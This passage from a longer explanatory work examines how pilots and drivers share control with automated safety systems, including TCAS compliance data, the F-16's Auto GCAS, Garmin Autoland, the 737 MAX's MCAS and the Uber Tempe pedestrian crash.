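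The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller had noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew had kept descending against the advisory. It also found two underlying causes. The rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and Skyguide's managers had for years tolerated having only one controller on duty at night. In 2004, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide and acquitted four other employees.

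The Japanese courts convicted the trainee and the supervisor beside him, and the Supreme Court upheld both convictions in 2010. The Swiss court convicted managers who, unlike the controllers, had decided how the night shift worked. Its verdict therefore fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone less well than the Japanese one does.

### The advisory outranks the controller

In a letter of 30 August 2002, ICAO asked its member states to make sure that airlines' procedures required crews to follow an advisory even against a controller's instruction. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) explains that the resulting rule requires pilots to respond immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The rule applies in all weather and all classes of airspace, even when the pilot can see the other aircraft. Once a crew reports that it is following an advisory, the controller may not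 try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that it is returning to its clearance.

Warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground take precedence over collision warnings, because a climb that stalls the aircraft replaces one danger with another. The pilot in command keeps final authority mainly in these cases. Flying at the aircraft's maximum altitude is not automatically an exception. Law describes two Boeing 737s that received an order to climb while at their certified ceiling. One pilot climbed only about 100 feet, which still increased the separation. The other thought he couldn't climb and instead descended towards an aircraft that TCAS II had correctly ordered to descend. A pilot who cannot comply fully should comply as far as possible and never do the opposite.

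Version 7.1 of the software corrected two faults in version 7.0. The most common order in the older version was "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which was meant to make pilots climb or descend more slowly. EUROCONTROL found many cases in which pilots climbed or descended faster instead, so the new version replaced the order with "Level off, level off". The older version could also fail to reverse its orders when one crew was disobeying and the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude, which is when a reversal is needed most. The new version detects that a crew is not complying and reverses the other crew's order, if at least ten seconds have passed since the first order and at least four remain before closest approach.

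### How often pilots obey

The usual worry about machines that give advice is automation bias, but the evidence on TCAS II suggests that pilots obey it too little.

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. Transponders report advisories to the ground, so the researchers could compare each advisory with what the aircraft did next. They examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and could judge compliance for about 1,030 of them. Their strict method, taken from industry guidance, counted an advisory as followed if the aircraft had reached roughly the required vertical speed after eight seconds. They checked again at 12 seconds if the advisory lasted that long. A second method allowed time for the pilot to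 react and the aircraft to change its vertical speed.

| Response | Strict method, 8 s | Strict method, 12 s | Second method, 8 s | Second method, 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | not separated | not separated | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The figure of 34% flown the opposite way is probably misleading. About nine in ten of those cases were orders to level off. Suppose a pilot is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute, close to the average when such orders came, and responds exactly as the standards assume. She takes five seconds to react, then reduces the climb by about 480 feet per minute every second. At the eight-second check she is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute, so the strict method would apparently record her as flying the wrong way. By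 12 seconds she has levelled off. Michalski and Drozdowski found that most of the "opposite" cases were late responses of this general kind, some much later than hers.

Slow aircraft are only part of the explanation. Crews did worst on orders to climb or descend, which are the most likely to mean a real conflict. They correctly followed at most about a third of these orders, by either method and however long the researchers waited. Radar delay may even have made compliance look better than it was. In *What's Going On Up There?*, an article on the study's first edition, Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) noted that the eight-second check could fall as late as 11 seconds after the advisory.

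Compliance did seem to matter in the closest encounters. By the strict method, crews who followed an order to descend had an average vertical separation of 407 feet from the other aircraft, compared with 60 feet for crews who did the opposite. But these averages come from four and two cases, respectively, and the researchers say they cannot determine from radar how much disobedience reduces safety. They also didn't study why crews failed to comply.

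Pilots report far less disobedience. EUROCONTROL's 2017 study included an anonymous online survey of 3,800 pilots. Of the 1,321 who had received an advisory in the previous five years and said how they had responded, 14.7% recalled at least one that they had not followed, or not followed precisely. EUROCONTROL's poster about the survey, *TCAS RA Not Followed*, misreports this share of pilots as 15% of advisories. The study's estimate for advisories is about 11%.

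The most common reason for disobeying, given in 45% of cases, was that the crew had seen the other aircraft or was avoiding it by eye. In another 15%, the crew said the advisory had ended before they could respond, and in 11% they were close to the ground. EUROCONTROL thought that about 38% of the reasons might be legitimate. Nearly half of the disobeyed advisories came below 3,000 feet, compared with 13.5% of the obeyed ones. Pilots near an airport often have other traffic in view, but the aircraft they see may not be the one that triggered the advisory, and it may be about to change course.

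Much of the gap between the survey and the radar study comes from what each one counted. Pilots remember refusing an order but may not know they obeyed one too slowly or too gently. By the second radar method, about 10% of crews did nothing or the opposite, which is close to the survey's 11%, although the survey's figure also includes some weak and excessive responses. Another 31% in the radar data moved the right way but not enough, and probably believed they were complying. Pilots may also have been reluctant to report breaking a rule, even anonymously, and 28% of those who admitted it declined to say how often.

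Lack of practice is probably part of the problem. Drozdowski and Michalski found one advisory for about every 6,600 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one roughly every eight years. Simulator training is supposed to provide the missing practice, but in the survey only about 30% of pilots had trained for orders that take an aircraft through the other's altitude, and none reported training for a reversal. FlightGlobal reported that the international associations of pilots and controllers called the trend of non-compliance "alarming" and suggested making advisories a focus of recurrent training.

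### Orders that are unnecessary or false

Many pilots who hesitate are right about the facts. About 65% of the advisories in the radar study were orders to level off, and these typically arise when nobody has made a mistake. Controllers often have one aircraft climb to a level 1,000 feet below another. TCAS II has no information about where the climb is meant to end, so it projects a collision if the aircraft is climbing quickly. The pilot knows the autopilot is about to level the aircraft off.

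The argument from coordination also applies to fewer encounters than the stories of near-collisions suggest. In 84% of the encounters that Michalski and Drozdowski recorded, only one of the two aircraft received an order. A pilot who used her own judgment in those cases could not have spoiled a coordinated manoeuvre, because the other crew had no order to follow.

But she has perhaps 20 seconds to work out which case she is in, and no reliable way to do it. Obeying an unnecessary order usually changes the aircraft's altitude by a few hundred feet and gives the controller some extra work, while disobeying a necessary one can destroy two aircraft. Strict obedience can therefore be the better policy even if most orders turn out to be unnecessary. Obeying sometimes has more serious consequences, because a large deviation can bring an aircraft close to a third one, as happened in one of Law's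 cases after another crew had disobeyed.

Frequent needless orders might still teach pilots to ignore the system. The survey offers little support for this, since only 6 of the 131 pilots who explained why they disobeyed said they hadn't trusted the advisory. But its questions were about single events, and pilots who had gradually lost their sense of urgency would not report that as distrust. The loss might instead lead to the slow, weak responses seen in the radar data.

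False orders are a harder problem than unnecessary ones. On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received TCAS alerts about aircraft that weren't there, and some abandoned their landings. Senator Ted Cruz said at a hearing later that month that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the alerts by testing counter-drone equipment. The rule has no explicit exception for an order that a pilot suspects is false, although EUROCONTROL's study lists this suspicion among the reasons for not following an order that may be reasonable. A pilot can seldom confirm the suspicion in time, because an aircraft may be there even if the pilot can't see it. The better remedy is for governments to keep other transmitters off the frequencies that TCAS II uses.

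Below about 1,100 feet TCAS II does not order aircraft to descend, and below about 1,000 feet, where a sudden manoeuvre could itself cause a crash, it issues no resolution advisories of any kind. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near the same Washington airport, killing 67 people. According to the preliminary report of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, the jet's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the impact. The jet was a few hundred feet above the river, too low for the system to order a climb. Because the crew had no order to obey, the collision is not evidence against obeying TCAS II, but it does show that the system leaves aircraft without orders where they are most crowded.

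ACAS X, a successor to TCAS II, is meant to give fewer unnecessary orders. Engineers wrote the rules for TCAS II by hand. For ACAS X, a computer uses a statistical model of how aircraft move to calculate in advance which action has the best expected result in each situation, a method known as dynamic programming. The calculation assigns a very large penalty to a collision and a smaller one to a needless or reversed order. The results are stored in a table. In flight, the system estimates the other aircraft's position and motion and looks up the action, which may be to do nothing. The penalties make the trade-off between safety and nuisance explicit, but people still have to choose them, and the result depends on how well the model matches real traffic.

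### Letting the autopilot carry out the order

Airbus instead removed the pilot's delay with a function that makes the autopilot carry out TCAS advisories. The autopilot changes the vertical speed to the required value plus 200 feet per minute, or to zero for an order to level off, then returns the aircraft to its selected altitude. If the pilot is flying by hand, the flight director bars show how to make the same manoeuvre. In 2017 the function was available for every Airbus model except the A340. EUROCONTROL's study identified it as the only safeguard available to crews that could limit the harm when pilots do not follow an advisory correctly.

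With this function, the autopilot follows the warning unless the pilot disconnects it, so her job changes from required deference to live supervision. This should help most with crews who respond too late or too gently, the largest group of non-compliers by the second radar method. It should help less with crews who have seen another aircraft and are sure they know better, although they would at least have to disobey deliberately.

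Airbus has also tried to prevent needless orders, which pilots may doubt. Once a traffic advisory sounds, a second function makes the aircraft approach its selected altitude more slowly, so that TCAS II no longer projects a collision with the aircraft 1,000 feet beyond that altitude.

Nobody has published good evidence of how much these functions improve compliance in service. Michalski and Drozdowski found no clear difference between Airbus and Boeing aircraft, but they sorted flights by model, not by whether the autopilot could fly an advisory. Flight recorders hold the data for a proper comparison. Airlines regularly use this data to check their own crews but typically don't share the results.

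## Aircraft systems that take control in an emergency

When an Airbus autopilot flies a TCAS order, the pilots have heard the warning and can watch the aircraft respond. Other systems are for emergencies when the pilot may be unable to watch. An F-16 can pull out of a dive while its pilot is unconscious, and some small aircraft can choose an airport and land there with nobody at the controls. MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX, also moved the controls without the pilots' approval, and it pushed two airliners into dives that killed 346 people.

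None of these systems needs approval before it acts. A conscious pilot can override each of them, though this was hard on the 737 MAX. Whether such a system should act alone depends on what would happen without it. A fighter two seconds from the ground would probably crash, while an airliner climbing normally after take-off would keep climbing.

### How an F-16 recovers by itself

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. A hard turn can drain enough blood from the brain to make a pilot pass out, and a pilot in cloud can lose track of which way is up. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2005 and 2006 study for the US Department of Defense,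 which found that the rate of these crashes had not changed despite numerous ground-warning systems. Warnings can't help a pilot who is unconscious, and a disoriented pilot may respond to them wrongly.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014, takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It locates the aircraft on a stored digital map of the terrain, projects its path, and compares that path with the ground ahead. The software contains a model of one recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a climb at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). The system starts this manoeuvre at the last moment when it would still clear the ground, allowing for errors in the map, the sensors and the model. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed.

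Two arrow-shaped marks on the pilot's display move toward each other as the automatic recovery approaches, so a pilot who is awake can pull up first. The pilot can also override the recovery or switch the system off.

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes how the system saved a student who blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g. His jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds while his instructor called "recover" over the radio. Then the jet rolled upright and climbed. The instructor didn't know whether the student or the software had done this until they watched the recording. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* reports two blackouts in 2020 in which the system began to recover the jets at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped, but the Air Force Safety Center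 judged that they would have been too late to recover on their own.

### Why avoiding needless recoveries comes first

The designers ranked three requirements. The first is to do no harm, so the system must not throw the aircraft out of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger. The second is not to interfere with low flying, attacks on ground targets, dogfights or close formation. The third is to prevent collisions. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) likewise puts preventing needless warnings above recovering the aircraft.

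This order makes sense even for a system meant to save lives, because the system can't save anyone if pilots have switched it off. Suppose one design could prevent 98% of crashes but interrupts so many flights that pilots leave it off half the time. It would prevent 49%. A design that acts later and could prevent only 90%, but always stays on, would prevent the full 90%. These numbers are invented, but *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study of a possible version for small private aircraft, notes that pilots often ignore or disable warning systems that raise needless alarms.

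The software also has many more chances to make a mistaken recovery than a useful one. An F-16 can fly for thousands of hours without ever being about to hit the ground, and the software could act wrongly at any point in that time. A sudden 5 g climb in close formation could cause a collision, and one during an attack could expose the pilot to enemy fire.

To find out when pilots would consider an automatic recovery needless, engineers had test pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The results suggested that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still clear the ground. Time works better than height above the ground, the criterion earlier designers used, because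 the same 1.5 seconds suits every type of aircraft once the recovery manoeuvre reflects how sharply that type can climb. At 600 miles per hour, an aircraft travels about 1,300 feet in 1.5 seconds, and all the errors in the map, the sensors and the model have to fit within that distance.

Because the system acts so late, some aircraft will still be lost. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the crashes in the historical record. In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. By a common statistical rule of thumb, and if the trials were independent, that result is still compatible with a failure rate of about one in 560 recoveries (1,670 ÷ 3). That rate would be far too high for an airliner's autopilot, but it would be excellent for a system that acts only when the pilot is otherwise about to die.

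The system still "met fierce resistance" from pilots, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation to Australian air safety investigators. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that false alarms were their main concern. The pilots accepted the system much more readily once they had seen that it rarely interfered. They also liked its manoeuvre because it was the one they had learned to fly.

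### How many pilots it has saved

The latest count, from 2 December 2026, is that Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary, gave these figures at a defence conference while announcing a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to install the system on Israeli F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), which relayed a report by the Israeli news service N12. The company's own page gives the same numbers. The US Air Force had predicted that the system would save 10 lives over the remaining service life of its F-16s. The US Navy will begin installing it on two of its aircraft types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

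Deciding whether a system saved an aircraft requires judging what the pilot would have done without it, and experts can disagree. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* examined three incidents involving the F-22 fighter. The F-22's version of the software uses a fixed minimum altitude set by the pilot. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three incidents as saves, but Lockheed Martin counted only one. In one of the disputed cases, the system sounded an alert and the pilot pulled up himself. The Safety Center called it a save because he was disoriented and would probably have kept descending without the alert.

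A count of saves also leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent or helped to cause. Still, the cases of unconscious pilots are strong evidence, since nobody else could have pulled the aircraft up in time.

### Garmin Autoland

In 1999 a Learjet lost cabin pressure, and air traffic controllers got no reply from its pilots for nearly four hours. The plane crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people aboard, including the golfer Payne Stewart. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, that accident directly inspired Emergency Autoland, a system by the electronics company Garmin that lands a small aircraft when its pilot cannot.

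A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing one button. It can also start by itself, for example after a related function has kept the aircraft in an emergency descent because cabin pressure is too low. The system first holds the wings level, or climbs to avoid nearby terrain, while it calculates a destination and a route. It chooses an airport based on fixed facts, such as runway size, and changing ones, such as wind and rain, which it receives by datalink. It then flies the approach, touches down, keeps to the middle of the runway, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. A synthetic voice announces the emergency over the radio.

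Autoland cannot *go around*, which means abandoning an approach, climbing away and trying again. Pilots might do this because a vehicle is on the runway or a gust has pushed the aircraft off course. With Autoland, someone would have to notice the problem and take over.

Airliners have landed themselves in fog for decades, but under stricter standards than Garmin's Autoland. They carry two or three sets of autopilots, radar altimeters and navigation equipment, and they need airports with suitable radio guidance. Small aircraft often use airports without that guidance, and Garmin thought the one-in-a-billion target would make Autoland unaffordable for most of these aircraft. Phil Straub, a Garmin executive, argued that a flight whose pilots are incapacitated is already in a "post-catastrophic" state, with a low chance of ending well. American and European regulators generally agreed to relax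 some of the standards, although neither Garmin nor the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has disclosed which ones. The FAA first certified Autoland in 2020.

As an invented example, suppose that 95% of flights with an incapacitated pilot end in a fatal crash, and that Autoland fails in 1% of landings. Installing Autoland would lower the risk of death in this situation from 95% to 1%. Making it almost perfect would remove most of the remaining risk, but if the added expense kept it out of even one aircraft in fifty, fewer people would survive overall. A 1% failure rate would be terrible for ordinary landings, so Garmin's argument for a less reliable system depends on the pilot being unable to fly.

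### Two conscious pilots over Colorado

In the first complete use of Autoland in a real emergency, both pilots were awake and chose to leave it on. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers, and suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks at once, and the emergency descent function and Autoland then engaged automatically. Autoland announced "pilot incapacitation" on the way to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, where it landed the plane safely.

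King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, on why the crew left Autoland in control. The aircraft was in cloud, over mountains and picking up ice, and the crew didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. They also could not keep some of Autoland's functions and cancel the rest. The company said that the pilots monitored the system and were ready to take over, and it cited the pilot in command's emergency authority.

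The crew's decision to leave Autoland on is defensible for other reasons too. A pilot short of oxygen often fails to notice that her judgment is impaired, so a crew that has just lost cabin pressure has reason to distrust its own confidence. If they had cancelled Autoland, they would also have had to manage the flight themselves, plan a route and diagnose the fault at the same time. The FAA told The Air Current that partially incapacitated pilots may use the system.

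The critics can point to the FAA-approved flight manual supplement, which limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. (King Air Magazine describes it as a tool for other emergencies too.) Two healthy professional pilots might well have landed the aircraft more reliably than a system certified to lower standards. If Autoland fails once in 100 landings and such a crew would fail once in 1,000, leaving it on makes a failed landing ten times as likely. Autoland also restricted the crew's use of the radio. A pilot flying nearby recorded one of them saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and another voice on the radio explained that they could not change frequency without cancelling Autoland.

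Nobody knows the real failure rates, so the safe landing doesn't settle the dispute. The decision seems reasonable given the ice, the mountains and the possible effects of oxygen shortage. It would be much harder to defend on a clear day with a minor fault, and regulators would be unwise to let it become a precedent for using Autoland whenever a flight gets difficult. The Cirrus aircraft parachute, which lowers a whole small plane to the ground, caused a similar dispute at first, when other pilots criticised some who used it when they might have landed normally. Cirrus credits it with saving 270 lives, and its use is now routine.

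The Air Current concluded that the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed if the landing had gone wrong, whether or not they had the information to supervise the system properly. There is reason to doubt that they did. The supplement describes Autoland only in outline and does not mention that the system cannot abort a landing and go around. It covers faults before departure and after an unintended activation, but not what a failure would look like during a real emergency. It is unclear whether any operator has developed formal training for pilots who monitor the system.

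Brandon Suarez of Reliable Robotics, a company developing an autopilot for every phase of flight, asked what information or ability a person must have before others can hold her accountable for an aircraft. For Autoland, she would need to know at least what it will do next and what it cannot do, above all that she must intervene if the runway is blocked. She would also need to know what a malfunction looks like and how much height she needs to recover from it. Taking over also requires skill, because the aircraft may be slow, close to the ground and in a crosswind when the autopilot disengages. It is fair to hold a pilot who has practised this accountable for taking over late. If a pilot has only read that the system lands the aircraft, others can hold her accountable for leaving it on, but hardly for failing to anticipate a limitation that nobody described to her.

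Garmin designed Autoland mainly for frightened passengers and intended its screen to keep their hands off the flight controls. The company is now reconsidering some of its assumptions, and the FAA has opened an investigation that may lead to new training and procedures.

### MCAS and the 737 MAX

MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, had a less urgent purpose, which was to make the 737 MAX handle as certification rules require. The aircraft's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward and higher on the wing, so they tend to push the nose up at a steep angle of attack. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It operated only when the wing flaps were retracted and a pilot was flying by hand.

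In Boeing's first design, MCAS activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high. Boeing later extended it to lower speeds, where the g-force would not be high, and dropped the g-force condition. It also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS read only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on each flight, so after these changes a single faulty sensor could activate it.

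Each MCAS activation took about nine seconds. The pilots could stop it with the electric switches that adjust the stabiliser, but five seconds after they let go, MCAS could start again if the sensor still showed a high angle. Pulling back on the control column, which stopped the stabiliser from moving the nose down on earlier 737s, didn't stop MCAS on the MAX. The pilots could cut power to the stabiliser's motor, but they first had to recognise what was wrong.

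Pilots had not heard of MCAS because Boeing had persuaded the FAA to leave it out of pilot manuals. Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. A stall warning shook the captain's control column, and other alerts showed that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Then MCAS, an automated flight-control function, began to push the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before he handed control to the first officer, who corrected too little. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

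Boeing and the FAA then told airlines about the danger and instructed crews to use an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa. The crew cut power to the stabiliser, as the procedure requires, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser back with the hand wheel in the cockpit. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off. All 157 people aboard died.

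### What the inquiries found

Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. They criticised MCAS's reliance on one sensor, the lack of information about the system in manuals and training, and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. They also found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had faced the same problem and cut power to the stabiliser, but left important details out of their report. On the accident flight, the crew coordinated poorly and struggled with the checklists, as they had in training.

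Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". The assumptions about crews behind that class had failed on Air France 447. Following guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and counter the stabiliser's movement within about four seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic. MCAS would have moved the stabiliser by about 1.1 degrees after four seconds and by the full 2.5 degrees after ten. Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alerts that a failed sensor would set off.

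The Ethiopian investigators blamed the repeated nose-down commands that followed the sensor failure. The American and French accident agencies, which took part in the inquiry, agreed that MCAS was central but objected that the final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance, including their high speed. The objection has some merit, but if a crew know the procedure and still can't recover, that is also evidence against a design that depends on the procedure.

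The US Department of Justice charged Boeing in 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States. The charge was that Boeing had deceived the FAA group that sets pilot training requirements, which did not know that MCAS could now act at low speeds. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines, and prosecutors deferred the case. In 2024 they decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. A new agreement in 2025 required no guilty plea, and the judge dismissed the charge in November of that year.

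Boeing paid heavily but was not convicted. It also accepted liability in 2021 for compensating the families of those killed on the Ethiopian flight. Prosecutors tried only one person, Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot for the MAX, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing's chief executive had suggested in April 2019 that crews had not completely followed the procedures, but the pilots did not become a moral crumple zone that absorbed most of the blame, probably because two new aircraft had crashed in similar ways within five months.

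Regulators around the world had grounded the MAX after the second crash. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020 with a redesigned MCAS. The new version compares both sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It activates only once each time the angle of attack rises, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the column. The manuals now describe MCAS, and pilots must train for its failures in a simulator.

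### Compared with what would have happened otherwise

LeClair and colleagues use a measure that can express much of the difference between these systems. They borrow it from airborne collision warnings and call it the *risk ratio*:

risk ratio = (crashes it cannot prevent + crashes it tries and fails to prevent + crashes it causes) ÷ crashes without it

Suppose a group of aircraft would have 100 crashes into terrain without a recovery system. With the system, 20 still happen in conditions it doesn't cover, 5 happen despite a recovery attempt, and the system causes 1. The risk ratio is 26 ÷ 100, or 0.26, so the system is well worth having. If the same aircraft would have had only one such crash without the system, and it prevented that one but caused another, the ratio would be 1 and the system would not have reduced the number of crashes.

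An F-16 close to the ground with an unconscious pilot is very likely to crash unless a system takes control, and so is a small aircraft whose only pilot has collapsed. The 737 MAX almost certainly had a low risk of crashing without MCAS. Airlines had flown earlier 737s without it for decades, and the redesigned MCAS switches itself off when its sensors disagree, which regulators would hardly have accepted if flying without it were dangerous. Because MCAS could prevent so few crashes, it was worth installing only if it was extremely unlikely to cause one.

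LeClair and colleagues similarly conclude from the MAX that a maker must show that its system prevents crashes and also consider carefully whether it could cause them in otherwise safe flight. For small aircraft, they suggest tolerating a failure to clear terrain up to once in 1,000 flight hours. A mistaken activation that creates a risk of collision should happen no more than once in 10,000 hours near airports and once in 100,000 hours in cruise. They also think an automatic recovery should succeed more often than an average pilot would at the same moment. These are contractors' proposals, not FAA policy, but they apply the F-16 designers' ranking to civil aircraft.

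The baseline, or what would happen without the system, can change after certification. In the Colorado case, there were two conscious pilots rather than an incapacitated one. Lyons and colleagues warned that fighter pilots who trust Auto GCAS too much might fly lower or more aggressively and use it as a combat tool. If they did, the old accident rate would no longer show what would happen without it, and an increase in saves might partly reflect pilots taking more risks.

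The ability to override a system is of little use to pilots who don't know what the system is doing. F-16 pilots know about Auto GCAS, can see a recovery coming and can switch it off beforehand. The King Air's pilots knew that Autoland had engaged and could cancel it, but they had little guidance on how to supervise it. The Lion Air crew had working switches but did not know that MCAS existed. The Ethiopian crew had received a warning and used the right switches, but by then regaining control took more force than they could apply.

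The harm from a false activation also depends on where the system sends the aircraft. Auto GCAS makes the aircraft climb away from the ground, which is usually safe outside combat and close formation. Autoland takes the aircraft to a runway, and an alert pilot normally has time to cancel it before the approach. MCAS pointed an airliner towards the ground shortly after take-off and again after each correction, so the pilots lost height while they tried to work out what was wrong.

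## Driving automation and the transfer of responsibility

The crews of the two 737 MAX aircraft had minutes to work out what was wrong, but a driver whose automation fails usually has seconds and no special training. Engineers have responded partly by designing some cars in which the person behind the wheel no longer has to supervise, and others in which nobody sits there.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. The levels differ mainly in who must watch the road and who must act when the system fails.

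| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who acts when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes briefly | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver, perhaps with no warning |
| 3 | Drives, within its operating limits | System | Driver, after a takeover request |
| 4 | Drives, within its operating limits | System | System |
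| 5 | Drives anywhere | System | System |

Private buyers can easily get Level 2 systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot or General Motors' Super Cruise. Level 3 cars are very rare and Level 5 cars do not exist, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the IIHS, an insurer-funded American road-safety institute.

A Level 2 driver supervises the car live, watching the road throughout and correcting mistakes that the car may not warn her about. At Level 3 she may look away while the system drives, but must take over when it issues a *takeover request*. The system therefore has to detect that it is about to reach its limits early enough for somebody who has not been watching the road to take over. If the system fails to detect a parked lorry, a Level 2 driver is supposed to see it, but a Level 3 system issues no request and probably nobody brakes.

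A Level 4 system handles its own failures by moving to a *safe fallback*, such as a controlled stop at the roadside. It needs no driver, so a Level 4 taxi can travel empty.

The level describes how the person and the system divide the work of driving, and is a poor guide to how well the system drives. A test car can also be intended for Level 4 but supervised like a Level 2 car, as Uber's was in Tempe, Arizona.

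### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The system was designed to do all the driving on a mapped 11.2-mile loop while an operator behind the wheel watched the road and intervened if necessary. The federal investigators' report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

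| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classes her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It changes to "bicycle"; the software soon predicts travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It changes to "other", partly in the car's path; the software plans to steer around |
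| 1.2 | It changes to "bicycle", fully in the path; steering around is no longer possible, and the software holds back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and a gentle slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions. It then treated her as stationary or predicted that she would move as objects of the new class usually do, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane meant along the lane. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

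Uber's engineers had also restricted the car's automatic braking. In an emergency the software waited one second, without alerting the operator, because the engineers feared that false alarms would cause violent and needless manoeuvres. After that second it braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact. By a rough calculation, braking at the system's maximum rate from 1.2 seconds before the collision would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph if the full force had come on instantly. But the system also limited how abruptly it could brake, and under that limit the car would still have been travelling at about 35 mph.

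The designers of the F-16's recovery system also put avoiding needless interventions first, but their system was the last safeguard and still acted when a crash was imminent. Uber's system relied on the operator to act at the last moment. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its software was driving.

Uber's procedures required the operator to hold her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake. She spent long periods looking down at a phone streaming a television show, and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Investigators estimated that time at two to four seconds, according to KVIA's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death*.

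Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It recorded its operators on video but rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB called long periods of distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that usually works. It concluded that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk.

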